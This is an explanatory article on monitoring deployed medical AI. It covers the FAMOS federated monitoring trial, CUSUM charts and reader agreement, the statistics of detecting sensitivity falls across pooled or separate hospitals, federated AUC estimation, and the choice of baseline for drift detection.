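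At site 1, 78 of the 898 X-rays (8.7%) exceeded the limit. That share doesn't measure the quality of the hospital's images, because the method flags a little under 10% of almost any set. If every X-ray changed after a software upgrade, a limit recalculated on the new images would again flag a little under 10%. To detect drift, the hospital would have to fix the limit on an earlier batch and apply it to later ones.

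Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the 78 flagged images had real quality problems, although their counts cover only 66 images, or 85%. Of these, 43 had poor patient positioning, 16 showed implants or medical devices and 12 had artefacts, with some images in more than one group. An implant isn't a fault in the image, though it might lead an AI to make mistakes. They don't report how many of the 820 unflagged X-rays had similar problems, or whether the AI made more mistakes on the flagged ones. The test can evidently pick out odd images, which a radiography manager might find useful, but its value as a warning of AI failure is still unknown.

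### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

The team monitored the AI's outputs with a version of the CUSUM chart that adjusts for patient characteristics. The AI may report more enlarged hearts one month only because its patients were older, and a plain count would then raise a false alarm.

The method first estimates, for each finding, the probability *p* that the AI will report it in a patient of a given age and sex. Luis and colleagues fitted this estimate on a baseline set of cases. The chart then asks whether each new result fits *p* better than it fits a world in which the odds of a positive have been multiplied by some factor OR. In that second world the probability is OR·*p* / (1 − *p* + OR·*p*). Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods gives the step that each X-ray adds to the chart:

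W = *y* ln(OR) − ln(1 − *p* + OR·*p*)

Here *y* is 1 if the AI reports the finding and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds (OR = 2). The second term is ln(1.2), or 0.18. A positive result adds 0.69 − 0.18 = 0.51, and a negative result subtracts 0.18. If 2 of the next 10 such patients are positive, as expected, the total falls by 0.44. If 4 are positive, it rises by 0.95. In the usual form of the chart, the total can't drop below zero, so a long period without problems doesn't hide a later one.

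The step also depends on how surprising the result is:

| Expected probability *p* | A positive adds | A negative subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

A second chart with OR set to 0.5 looks for under-reporting in the same way.

The chart is slow for rare findings. With an alarm limit of 3, it would take roughly 60 X-rays to raise an alarm after an AI's odds of a positive had doubled for a finding with a *p* of 0.2, but about 400 for one with a *p* of 0.02. Those 400 would be nearly half of all the X-rays from site 1.

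At site 1, the first vendor's product crossed a limit for three findings. It over-reported diffuse upper airspace opacity and under-reported aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta. The second vendor's product crossed one limit, for over-reporting mediastinal mass. No other chart crossed a limit.

Luis and colleagues think this suggests that the method can pick out meaningful changes without sending staff too many alerts. But the result may also be due to chance. Each chart had a false alarm rate of about 5%, and the team did not correct for running many charts. Monitoring two products with 20 findings each, in both directions, would take 80 charts, and four of those would be expected to signal even if nothing had changed. The charts also adjusted only for age and sex, though the sample had been built around four other characteristics too.

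Even a real signal would be hard to interpret, because *y* records what the AI reported, not what the patient had. A rise in positives could mean that the AI has started to make errors or that more patients are ill. The MHRA notes that filtering the data by medical condition can help, but that the two causes are not always easy to tell apart.

### Readers who agreed more and more

Four readers at each site took part in the test of human agreement, two for each AI product. Each reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months and accepted or rejected the AI's output. Readers could accept an output only if they agreed with every finding the AI had reported, so a product that reports more findings will tend to get lower agreement.

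At site 1, agreement started at about 72% and stayed flat, changing by −0.010 per session on the log-odds scale (*p* = 0.72). At site 2, it started at about 70% and rose by 0.074 per session on the same scale (*p* = 0.02). The odds of agreement at site 2 therefore grew by about 8% each session, which would take the agreement rate to a little over 80% by the end.

The team also drew a CUSUM chart for each reader, and none of the eight crossed the control limits. At site 2, one reader's line rose towards the upper limit, another's fell, a third's stayed near zero and the fourth's fluctuated. One reader may therefore account for much of the average rise. The statistical model allowed the readers to start at different levels but assumed that they all changed at the same rate, so the *p* value of 0.02 is probably too low. The MHRA similarly warned that combining the interim results by site or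 disease could hide one reader's influence on the trend.

The sites also differed in who was reading and when. Most Leeds readers were radiographers with over ten years' experience, who read in daytime sessions set aside for the study. The Glasgow readers were trainees who fitted the sessions around clinical duties, some of them at night. Tired, junior readers may rely on an AI more, but they may also have learned during the study when it was right, and these explanations are indistinguishable without a ground truth.

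Published accounts have not always distinguished rising agreement with the AI from automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. The company's product description, *Newton’s Tree’s Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, treats rising agreement as itself a sign of automation bias. In *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, on the Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust website, Shuaib says one site showed higher automation bias. The paper he co-wrote is inconsistent. Its abstract says the trend suggests "evolving automation bias", while its results section treats the trend as a reason for further investigation and not as direct evidence of bias.

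### Thirty days

The input and output results above come from site 1 alone. FAMOS kept the raw data behind those two signals for only 30 days, and the data from site 2 had expired by the time the team tried to extract it. The team could therefore compare only reader agreement between the sites.

In the interim analysis, the Glasgow X-rays fell into four distinct clusters. The MHRA thought these probably corresponded to the four hospitals that supply Glasgow's images. If so, a single average for Glasgow would hide differences between the hospitals. The MHRA called for further analysis to confirm the match, but the team could not do it once the data had expired.

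Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic extraction in future, both of which are easy to arrange. Under federated monitoring, each hospital holds the only copy of its records, whereas a registry would have had its own. The loss points to this weakness but doesn't show that federated monitoring can't work. Deleting records quickly protects patients, but it also prevents anyone from using them to answer a new question.

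### Distributions that an auditor cannot see

The FAMOS team presents local processing as a way to give hospitals, vendors and regulators a shared view of AI without exposing patient information. Critics reply that this view leaves out the records, which an auditor most needs. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, point out that if the records stay hidden, nobody outside the hospital can check them for differences between machines or for inconsistent labels. Federation leaves these hazards in place and "removes the view of them". Their review concerns genomics, but the same problem arises in radiology.

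Suppose two hospitals use the same haemorrhage detector. Each has 100 scans reported as a definite bleed, of which the AI flagged 90, and 30 reported as a possible bleed, of which it flagged 9. Hospital A counts possible bleeds as bleeds and hospital B doesn't, so hospital A reports a sensitivity of 76% (99 out of 130) and hospital B reports 90%. The coordinator concludes that the AI is failing at hospital A, although it performed identically at both. Anyone who could read the reports would soon see why the figures differ.

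İlgen and colleagues want federated networks to make verification one of their main services, and don't conclude that the records should be pooled. Each site would send diagnostics that describe its data, and the network would report each site's results and the differences in performance between sites. In the example, a count of definite, possible and absent bleeds from each hospital would reveal the problem without any reports leaving the hospital. They also argue that testing a finished model across sites may be worth more than training one across sites, because it is cheaper and can start sooner.

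Sharing only results works well for problems that people anticipate, but whoever writes the monitoring program may not think to ask for possible bleeds separately. A pooled registry lets an analyst browse the data and notice something odd. A federated network can partly make up for this by sending hospitals a new query when someone suspects a problem, as long as the hospitals still have the records. At Glasgow, such a query would have come too late. Each additional breakdown also reveals a little more about the patients in it.

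Participants in the MHRA workshop observed that FAMOS could miss a gradual decline in one group of patients, because hospitals' demographic data are often incomplete and the dashboard doesn't use them. A central registry would have the same problem if the hospitals hadn't recorded the data.

İlgen and colleagues also doubt that federation will reach the hospitals that most need help. To take part, a hospital needs a secure computing environment, consistent coding and staff to look after the data, and large urban centres are the most likely to have these. Benjamin and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2020. A company can install the monitoring software, but both trusts in the FAMOS trial were large tertiary centres, so the trial does not show how a small hospital would manage.

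## Does pooling find a failure sooner?

A small hospital sees few patients with any one disease, so it takes a long time to notice a modest fall in an AI's accuracy. Pooling its cases with those of other hospitals works very well when the AI has the same fault at all of them, but when only one hospital has a fault, the other hospitals' cases mask it.

### Twenty hospitals with the same fault

Take an AI that finds 90% of the bleeds on head CTs, and let its sensitivity fall to 80%. Each hospital sees 10 patients with a bleed a month. Assume that the hospital knows the 90% baseline exactly, has a correct label for every bleed, tests only for a fall, and looks at the data once. It accepts a 5% false alarm rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. (In practice it would have to estimate the baseline as well, which adds to every figure below.) The number of bleeds it needs is

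n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The formula is an approximation that is close enough to compare the arrangements, though an exact calculation gives nearly 80.

One hospital needs 7 months to see 69 bleeds. A network of 20 hospitals that all have the fault sees 200 bleeds a month and reaches 69 in about 10 days.

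The difference in missed bleeds is just as large. The fault makes the AI miss one more bleed in every ten. A pooled test raises the alarm after about 7 extra misses across the network. If the 20 hospitals test separately, each has about 7 extra misses before its own alarm, or about 140 in all.

Small falls need far more data to detect because the formula divides by the size of the fall. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 250 bleeds, which is 25 months at one hospital and 5 or 6 weeks for 20 hospitals pooling their data. A fall to 70% takes only about 20 bleeds, so one hospital would detect it in two months. Pooling therefore matters most for modest faults with a shared cause, such as a vendor update sent to every customer.

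### One hospital with a fault of its own

If the AI fails at only one of the 20 hospitals, pooled sensitivity drops from 90% to 89.5%, and a pooled test needs about 22,600 bleeds to detect so small a change. The network would take over nine years to collect that many. In that time the AI would miss about 113 extra bleeds at that hospital.

Site tests do much better, but if the coordinator runs 20 of them at a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which gives each hospital's test a false alarm rate of 0.25%. Each test then needs about 139 bleeds, or 14 months.

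A hospital that tests only itself, at the full 5%, still finds the fault in 7 months. With the baseline known, the other 19 hospitals' bleeds carry no information about this hospital's AI, and correcting for 20 tests doubles the wait. The coordinator could relax the correction, since a false alarm may require no more than a review of some scans. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to a less strict approach, limiting the share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of any false alarm.

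Many faults will fall between these extremes. The table shows how long a pooled test takes as the fault spreads through the network.

| Hospitals with the fault (of 20) | Pooled sensitivity | Bleeds needed | Time for the pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 22,600 | 9.4 years |
| 2 | 89.0% | 5,700 | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 88.5% | 2,600 | 13 months |
| 5 | 87.5% | 950 | 5 months |
| 10 | 85.0% | 250 | 5–6 weeks |
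| 20 | 80.0% | 69 | 10 days |

Corrected site tests take 14 months to find a given faulty hospital, but the first alarm tends to come earlier when several hospitals are faulty. The pooled test and the site tests detect the fault equally fast when roughly five to seven of the 20 hospitals have it.

A coordinator can run both pooled and site tests on the same figures. It could give half of its 5% to a pooled test and divide the other half among 20 site tests. A fault at every hospital would then take 13 days to find instead of 10, and a fault at one hospital about 15 and a half months instead of 14. Those delays seem small given that both cases are covered.

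It could also group hospitals by suspected cause. Suppose the network uses four makes of scanner, each at five hospitals, and the AI fails on one make. Testing each make separately, with the 5% split four ways, takes about 102 bleeds per make, which five hospitals see in two months. The pooled test on the whole network would take five months. But someone has to think of the grouping beforehand, and each hospital has to record which scanner took each image.

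Tolerance margins make dilution worse. Hospitals may not want an alarm for every small fall, so Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether performance has dropped by more than a set amount. With a margin of five points, the test checks whether sensitivity is below 85%, and a true value of 80% is only five points below that. One hospital would need about 340 bleeds, nearly three years' worth, to detect the fault, while twenty hospitals with the same fault would need about 7 weeks. But if the fault affects ten or fewer of the twenty hospitals, a pooled test with this margin can't be relied on to detect it, however long it runs, because pooled sensitivity never falls below 85%.

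The same dilution happens inside a single hospital. Dolin and colleagues warn that average figures can hide a decline in one group of patients. If sensitivity falls by ten points in a group that makes up one in 20 patients, the hospital's overall sensitivity falls by only half a point.

### Looking every month

In practice, a monitor has to guard against false alarms from repeated looks at the data. If a hospital splits its 5% false-alarm rate over 12 monthly looks, each look needs about 127 bleeds instead of 69 to have the same power. If 20 hospitals with the same fault pool their data, that takes 19 days of data instead of 10.

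A CUSUM chart wastes less data because it carries its total forward from case to case. For a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, each missed bleed adds 0.69 to the chart and each detected bleed subtracts 0.12. While the AI works normally, the chart loses an average of 0.037 per bleed and stays near zero. After the fall, it gains an average of 0.044 per bleed. This average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much each bleed helps, on average, to distinguish the faulty AI from the sound one.

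*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews the theory of such charts. For large γ, no method can have an average delay much below log(γ) / I, where γ is the average number of cases between false alarms and I is the divergence. Doubling the time between false alarms therefore adds 0.69 / 0.044, or about 16 bleeds, to this minimum delay. One hospital sees 16 bleeds in about seven weeks, but twenty hospitals with the same fault see that many in a little over two days, so a network can use much stricter limits.

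Standard approximations for the chart give a fuller comparison:

| Who runs the chart | False alarms accepted | Average bleeds before the alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital alone | One in ten years at that hospital | About 66 | Under 7 months |
| Network, fault at all 20 hospitals | One in ten years across the network | About 130 | About 20 days |
| Network, fault at one hospital, with a chart for each site | One in ten years across the network | About 130 | About 13 months |

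The two network charts need the same number of bleeds, supplied by 20 hospitals in one case and by a single hospital in the other.

Statisticians have also studied how to combine the charts when nobody knows how many hospitals have a fault. If only one can be affected, the coordinator can run a chart for each hospital and raise an alarm when any chart crosses its limit, a rule that *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) credits to Tartakovsky. Alternatively, each hospital can send its current chart total for the coordinator to add up. According to Halme and Koivunen, the sum also works well when the change reaches different places at different times, as the software upgrade did with the four Scottish mammography machines.

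In a simulation of ten data streams in *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), the highest single chart gave the earlier alarm when one or two streams had changed, and the sum of the charts was faster when three or more had. Three in ten is close to the proportion at which the pooled test and the site tests perform equally well, which is five to seven hospitals in 20.

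Healthy hospitals add noise to the sum. Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce this noise by assuming that only a fraction p of the streams has changed. If x is the strength of one hospital's evidence of a change, on a logarithmic scale, they add log(1 − p + p·eˣ) to the sum instead of x. With p = 0.05, weak evidence of 1 adds only 0.08, while strong evidence of 6 adds 3. Nineteen healthy hospitals that each scored 1 by chance would add a total of 1.6 instead of 19.

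The best method depends on how many streams change. Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated streams, changing 1, 25, 50 or 100 of them while keeping the overall strength of the change constant. Methods built for changes that affect few streams, including Xie and Siegmund's, were fastest when very few streams changed, and a method that assumes many small changes improved as more streams changed. Halme and Koivunen suggest running one method of each kind side by side.

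### What federation recovers

These sensitivity tests don't need case-level records in one place. Each hospital sends the number of bleeds its AI found and the number it missed, and the coordinator keeps these counts separate for the site tests and adds them for the pooled test. Cormode and Markov (2022), in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, list the error from summing counts as zero for recall (another name for sensitivity), precision (the share of the AI's flags that are correct) and accuracy. The same holds for specificity. If hospitals label their cases in the same way, a central registry would find the fault no earlier than a federated network.

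Some networks would use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the coordinator see the sum of the hospitals' figures but not each hospital's own figure. The pooled test would still work, but each hospital would have to run its own site test. The coordinator also couldn't group hospitals by scanner make unless it asked for a separate sum for each make.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can't be added up in this way. It is the probability that the AI gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Computing it exactly means comparing every diseased patient with every healthy one, including pairs from different hospitals.

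AUCs calculated separately at each site don't show how scores compare between sites. In a small example, hospital A's AI scores two scans with bleeds at 0.4 and 0.5, and two clear scans at 0.1 and 0.2. Hospital B's scanner pushes every score up, so its bleeds get 0.8 and 0.9 and its clear scans 0.6 and 0.7. Each hospital has a perfect AUC of 1, so the average is also 1. In the pooled data, hospital A's bleeds score below hospital B's clear scans, so only 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. The lower figure matters if both hospitals use the same threshold, because no single threshold can separate bleeds from clear scans at both.

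Hospitals can get round this with a histogram. They agree on a set of score ranges, or bins, and each sends the coordinator the number of diseased and healthy patients in every bin. The coordinator adds the histograms and can then order every pair of patients whose scores are in different bins. It counts half a point for each pair in the same bin. Cormode and Markov show that, if the scores are spread fairly smoothly, the error shrinks with the square of the number of bins, and they consider 100 bins or fewer enough for a very accurate result. This fits the result from Sentinel's partners, whose binned figure differed from the pooled one by 0.0001.

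*Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (Xu and Cormode, 2025) uses histograms to estimate the whole ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. With about 100 points on the distribution of scores, the area between the estimated curve and the true one was often close to 0.001. Averaging the hospitals' separate curves does not give the right curve when their patients differ.

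The error can be larger for rare diseases. It was below 0.01 for the precision-recall curve, but Xu and Cormode's main guarantee assumes at least one diseased patient for every ten healthy ones. Below that ratio, the possible error grows as the disease becomes rarer. Chavoshi and colleagues' year of head CTs fell below it, with one scan showing a bleed for every 14 without. Any noise that the hospitals add for privacy increases the error further.

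### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between the pooled test, which treats the 20 hospitals as one, and the site tests, which treat them as unrelated. It assumes that the hospitals are similar but not identical, and moves each hospital's estimate towards the network's average by an amount that depends on how much data the hospital has.

A simple version of partial pooling treats the network's average as if it were extra cases at every hospital. Suppose it counts as 50 bleeds, of which the AI found 45. A small hospital whose AI found 14 of 20 bleeds has a raw sensitivity of 70% and a partially pooled estimate of (14 + 45) / (20 + 50), or 84%. A large hospital with the same raw sensitivity, from 140 of 200 bleeds, gets (140 + 45) / (200 + 50), or 74%. A hierarchical model works on the same principle but learns from the data how far to move each estimate. In *Centers performance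 for end-stage kidney replacement therapy*, the estimates for transplant centres with few patients moved most.

Partial pooling gives steadier estimates and fewer false alarms about small hospitals that have had a run of bad luck. It can also hide the fault that monitoring is meant to find. If 19 hospitals are all close to 90%, the model will estimate that hospitals hardly differ and will pull its estimate for the twentieth strongly towards the rest. The method is better for estimating a typical hospital's performance than for detecting an unusual one. Xie and Siegmund's rule suits alarms better because it allows for a few hospitals that differ from the rest.

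A funnel plot keeps the raw figures and adjusts the limits instead. *Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* lists four parts: the measure on the vertical axis, a target, the precision of each hospital's figure on the horizontal axis, and control limits that narrow as precision improves. Analysts often draw two sets of limits, which a hospital performing at the target would cross by chance 5% and 0.2% of the time.

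With a target of 90%, a hospital whose AI has found 80% of its bleeds is inside both sets of limits after 20 bleeds, outside the inner limits after 70, and outside both after 139. A coordinator can draw the plot from counts that a federated network already collects.

Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets*, drew a funnel plot for QRISK2, a model that predicts heart disease and stroke, across 364 general practices in Britain. The average AUC was 0.83, but they expected the true AUC in a new practice to be between 0.76 and 0.88. The plot showed that the model did much worse in some practices than their size could explain.

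Their other example shows that an average can mislead. Across 12 studies, a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg predicted on average 1.02 times as many cases as occurred, which is almost perfect. But for a new group of patients, the plausible range was 0.38 to 2.72 times.

Neither method works well for a hospital with very few cases. *Observed to expected or logistic regression to identify hospitals* simulated the search for hospitals with unusually high or low death rates in Norway, where many hospitals are small. Every method had very low power for the small hospitals, and a minimum of about 500 patients per hospital seemed appropriate. The paper suggests that small hospitals might accept a somewhat higher false alarm rate in return for more power, which is the opposite of dividing the 5% by 20.

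*Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) compared different degrees of pooling for estimating how often an AI's reading of a chest X-ray would agree with a hospital's own labels. The study used X-ray collections from three institutions in the US and Spain, treating each in turn as a new site with only 25 to 200 labelled AI judgments. It measured the estimates' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of agreement and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

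| How the estimate used the data | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agreement rate for all institutions | 0.118 |
| Hierarchical model that learns how much to pool | 0.109 |
| Local labels only | 0.086 |
| Local counts, with a starting estimate based mostly on the other institutions | 0.085 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from local labels. Using the other institutions as a starting point improved the score by only 0.0003, less than the change Yu and colleagues saw when they ran related models on a different version of their software. The advantage over models that share their settings across sites came mostly from one US hospital, whose intensive-care patients differed greatly from those at the other institutions. Yu and colleagues regard that advantage as exploratory because the study included only three institutions.

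The uncertainty ranges around the best-scoring estimates were meant to contain the later result 95% of the time, but did so only 87% of the time. At the intensive-care hospital, the most unusual site, the figure was 78%. A monitor that used such ranges as alarm limits would raise more false alarms than planned, especially at that hospital. However, the experiment measured agreement at a single point in time and didn't test how quickly any method would detect a change.

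### How many images the experiments needed

Label-free monitoring also has a sample-size problem. Two 2024 experiments measured it by comparing a set of earlier medical images with a set of newer ones.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina from diabetic patients. Their best method trained a neural network to tell the old images from the new ones and then checked on further images whether it did better than chance. If it did, the images had changed. With 1,000 training images from each set, it detected three simulated shifts at these rates:

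| New images tested | Lower image quality | More patients with other illnesses | Change in patients' sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 36% | 6% |
| 50 | 47% | 97% | 4% |
| 100 | 81% | 100% | 8% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The detection rates in the last column are no better than the false alarm rate. With 30,000 training images, the method detected the change in patients' sex 79% of the time. Collecting training images is the greater burden for a small clinic. A clinic that took 100 photographs a month would need ten months to collect 1,000 new images before it could start testing, unless it pooled its images with those of other clinics.

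*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Canada. The researchers raised the proportion of male patients by different amounts and varied the number of images. The drift test never reached statistical significance with 500 images, but with 4,000 it did once the increase was 40%. They point out that a large provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a smaller one may need months.

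Kore and colleagues also had a real change to detect, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. Their image-based test detected it after some delay, but the AI's average AUC over 14 conditions hardly changed. In their simulated shifts, the average figures also changed little, and the scores for individual conditions were the most likely to show a change. Averaging over conditions can therefore hide a fault, just as averaging over hospitals can. As with Clalit's blood test, detecting drift sooner doesn't necessarily mean detecting a failure sooner.

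In the most recent experiment, from October 2026, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tested the monitor in *AEGIS*, a proposed system for managing updates to medical AI, on real differences between two hospitals. They used intensive-care records from hospital A as the reference, then drew batches of patients from hospital A, where nothing had changed, and from hospital B. The drift score is in effect the share of 34 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, that differ significantly from the reference. The monitor reacts when the score reaches 0.30.

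| Patients in the batch | Average drift score, hospital B | Hospital B batches detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |

The batches from hospital A raised no false alarms. The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row, but the score rose with batch size because a larger batch makes more of the 34 differences statistically significant. At 100 patients, the scores already separated the two hospitals' batches perfectly, since hospital A's were almost all zero, so a lower limit would have caught the shift with a fifth of the data. Anyone running such a monitor across a network would need to set each hospital's limit according to its batch size, or the small hospitals would never trigger an alarm.

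## Which baseline should a hospital's AI be compared with?

A small hospital usually has too little baseline data and too few new cases, and both affect how soon a monitor signals. It can take its baseline from its own past cases, from other hospitals, or from the data the developer used to train or validate the AI. The choice of baseline is separate from where the records are stored and whether the test pools cases from several hospitals.

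### What a small reference costs

The calculation that a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes 69 bleeds to detect assumed that the hospital knew the 90% exactly. Now suppose that the hospital has to estimate its baseline from as many bleeds as it later tests. For the same 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, each period needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 155

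At 10 bleeds a month, the hospital would spend over 15 months collecting the reference. If the fault then appeared, the hospital would need another 15 months to detect it.

A longer reference shortens the wait after a fault, but only up to a point.

| Bleeds in the reference | New bleeds needed | Wait at 10 bleeds a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No number is enough | – |
| 60 | About 1,400 | Over 11 years |
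| 100 | 223 | 22 months |
| 155 | 155 | 15–16 months |
| 500 | 111 | 11 months |
| Unlimited | 99 | 10 months |

(Even an unlimited reference doesn't bring the figure down to 69. This formula takes the random variation from the new data, which vary more at 80% than at 90%, while the earlier one set its alarm limit from the known 90%.)

With 50 bleeds in the reference, chance alone could put the estimated baseline anywhere from about 82% to 98%, and new cases don't correct that error. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) derives the same kind of limit for tests that compare how often each category of input occurs. If the reference is too small to detect a given size of drift, a longer monitoring window can't make up for it, and the hospital has to enlarge the reference first.

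Other hospitals' cases can supply a baseline for a hospital that doesn't know its own. Twenty hospitals with 10 bleeds a month each would together collect 500 in two and a half months, and any one of them could then start testing. This works only if the AI normally performs about equally well at all of them. If a hospital already knows its baseline, other hospitals' cases don't help it find a fault that occurs only there.

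A monitor that doesn't account for the error in its reference will raise too many alarms. Ba's example is the Population Stability Index (PSI), a drift measure common in industry. If p is the share of patients in a category in the reference and q is the share in the new data, the PSI is the sum of (p − q) × ln(p/q) over all categories. Practitioners usually read a PSI under 0.10 as little change and 0.25 or more as a reason to act. These cut-offs are the same for any sample size. With five categories and 50 patients in each period, the PSI averages about 0.16 when nothing has changed. With 1,000 patients in each period, a PSI of 0.05 counts as little change, although chance would almost never produce it.

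An analyst can account for the sizes of both samples by multiplying the population stability index (PSI) by nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference cases and m the number of new cases, and comparing the result with a standard statistical limit. Ba calculates that if the analyst instead treats an estimated reference as exact, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate gives false alarms about 31% of the time, given five categories and equal numbers of reference and new cases.

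The quantity nm/(n + m) also acts as the effective sample size in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, such as the AI's scores last year and this month. The test calculates the share of patients at or below each possible score in each period, then finds the largest gap between the two shares at any score. At a 5% false alarm rate, it signals a change if that gap exceeds about 1.36 / √(nm/(n + m)).

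| Cases in the reference | Effective size with 100 new cases | Gap needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 14 | 12 | 0.39 |
| 39 | 28 | 0.26 |
| 171 | 63 | 0.17 |
| 235 | 70 | 0.16 |

A gap of 0.43 is very large. If half of the reference patients scored below 0.3, more than nine in ten new patients would have to score below 0.3 to reach it. A hospital with 11 reference patients gains almost nothing by waiting for more cases, since even a million new ones would lower the required gap only to 0.41.

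Dolin and colleagues list the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a general-purpose choice for moderate samples, but prefer the Anderson–Darling test when differences in the extremes matter. Those differences often matter for a screening AI, because the few patients with cancer tend to have the highest scores.

### Hospitals that differ from the network

A large reference from other hospitals avoids the problem of a small local one, but if the hospital has always differed from the others, the test will report that difference as drift. Suppose a hospital's scores have always differed from the network's by 0.2. A batch of 100 patients compared with a network reference of 235 cases would set off the alarm most of the time, even with nothing wrong. The comparison can also miss a real decline, because an AI that normally finds 95% of bleeds at one hospital could drop to 90% and still match a network baseline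 of 90%.

The same model often performs differently from one hospital to another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from a large US supplier of electronic health records. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at one institution to 0.92 at another. To find 60% of the sepsis cases, one institution would have had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. If a coordinator compared every hospital with an AUC of 0.87, the hospital with the lowest AUC would trigger a constant alarm, while the AUC at the highest could fall by 0.05 without triggering one.

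Some of the variation comes from the patients rather than the hospital. In the retinal photographs that Koch and colleagues used, the AI's sensitivity for diabetic eye disease that needs referral was 66% overall, 66% in Latin American patients and 54% in white patients. At a clinic with only white patients, the AI's sensitivity would appear to have fallen 12 points below the overall figure. The coordinator can correct for this by calculating the sensitivity expected for that clinic's mix of patients. If half of a clinic's patients with the disease are white and half are Latin American, the expected sensitivity is 60%. A federated network could do this from counts for each group, provided that the hospitals record the groups.

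The mix of patients in the reference also affects which shifts a monitor can detect. Koch and colleagues simulated a clinic whose patients all came from one ethnic group. With 100 training images and 500 test images, their best method detected a shift to white patients every time. White patients made up 11% of the reference. The method needed 2,000 training images to detect a shift to Latin American patients, who made up about 70%, almost every time. A network reference dominated by a few large hospitals will therefore be least sensitive to changes that make a site more like those hospitals.

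Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested whether ordinary differences between hospitals are enough to trigger a drift alarm. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their AI used 91 variables, mostly laboratory tests and administrative data, to predict every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The drift detector did not use patient outcomes. It compared the AI's predictions for a baseline group with those for a new group, using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two samples.

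Five of the hospitals were academic and two were community hospitals. The detector found a shift when the baseline came from community hospitals and the new patients from academic ones, but not when the two were swapped. The distance between two samples doesn't depend on their order, so the results probably differed because the team trained a new model on the baseline hospitals each time. The alarm was justified at least for patients aged 65 or over, for whom the AUC of the model trained in community hospitals fell by 0.05 at academic ones.

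The same detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, although a hospital might have expected that change to matter. At a third hospital, a change in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests did cause a detectable shift, and the AI's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Detection also depended on the period compared. The pandemic as a whole produced no detectable shift, but a 14-day rolling window showed one in April 2020, during Ontario's first wave.

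These results support comparing a hospital with others of its type, as Assess-AI does, though type accounts for only part of the difference between hospitals. When Subasri and colleagues adjusted their AI for each type of hospital, it improved everywhere except at one academic hospital, where it did best when they left another academic hospital out of the training data. They were studying training, not monitoring, but if one hospital's data are poor for training an AI to be used at another, they will probably also be a poor baseline for monitoring it there.

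The study's team fitted the detector on 10,000 patients and got the best results from drift-triggered updates when each test used 1,000 hospital stays. The seven hospitals averaged about 1,900 patients a year each, so one of them alone would have needed about five years to collect the 10,000 patients and about half a year to collect enough stays for each test.

### Baselines that go out of date

A reference dataset that takes five years to collect will include patients from five years ago. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had a problem with old data when they tested Google's mammography AI silently at two London screening services in 2023, using a recall threshold they had set on data from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other,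 compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

The AI ranked the images as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, so a monitor that tracked only the AUC would have reported no problem. Newer machines may account for part of the rise in the recall rate. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

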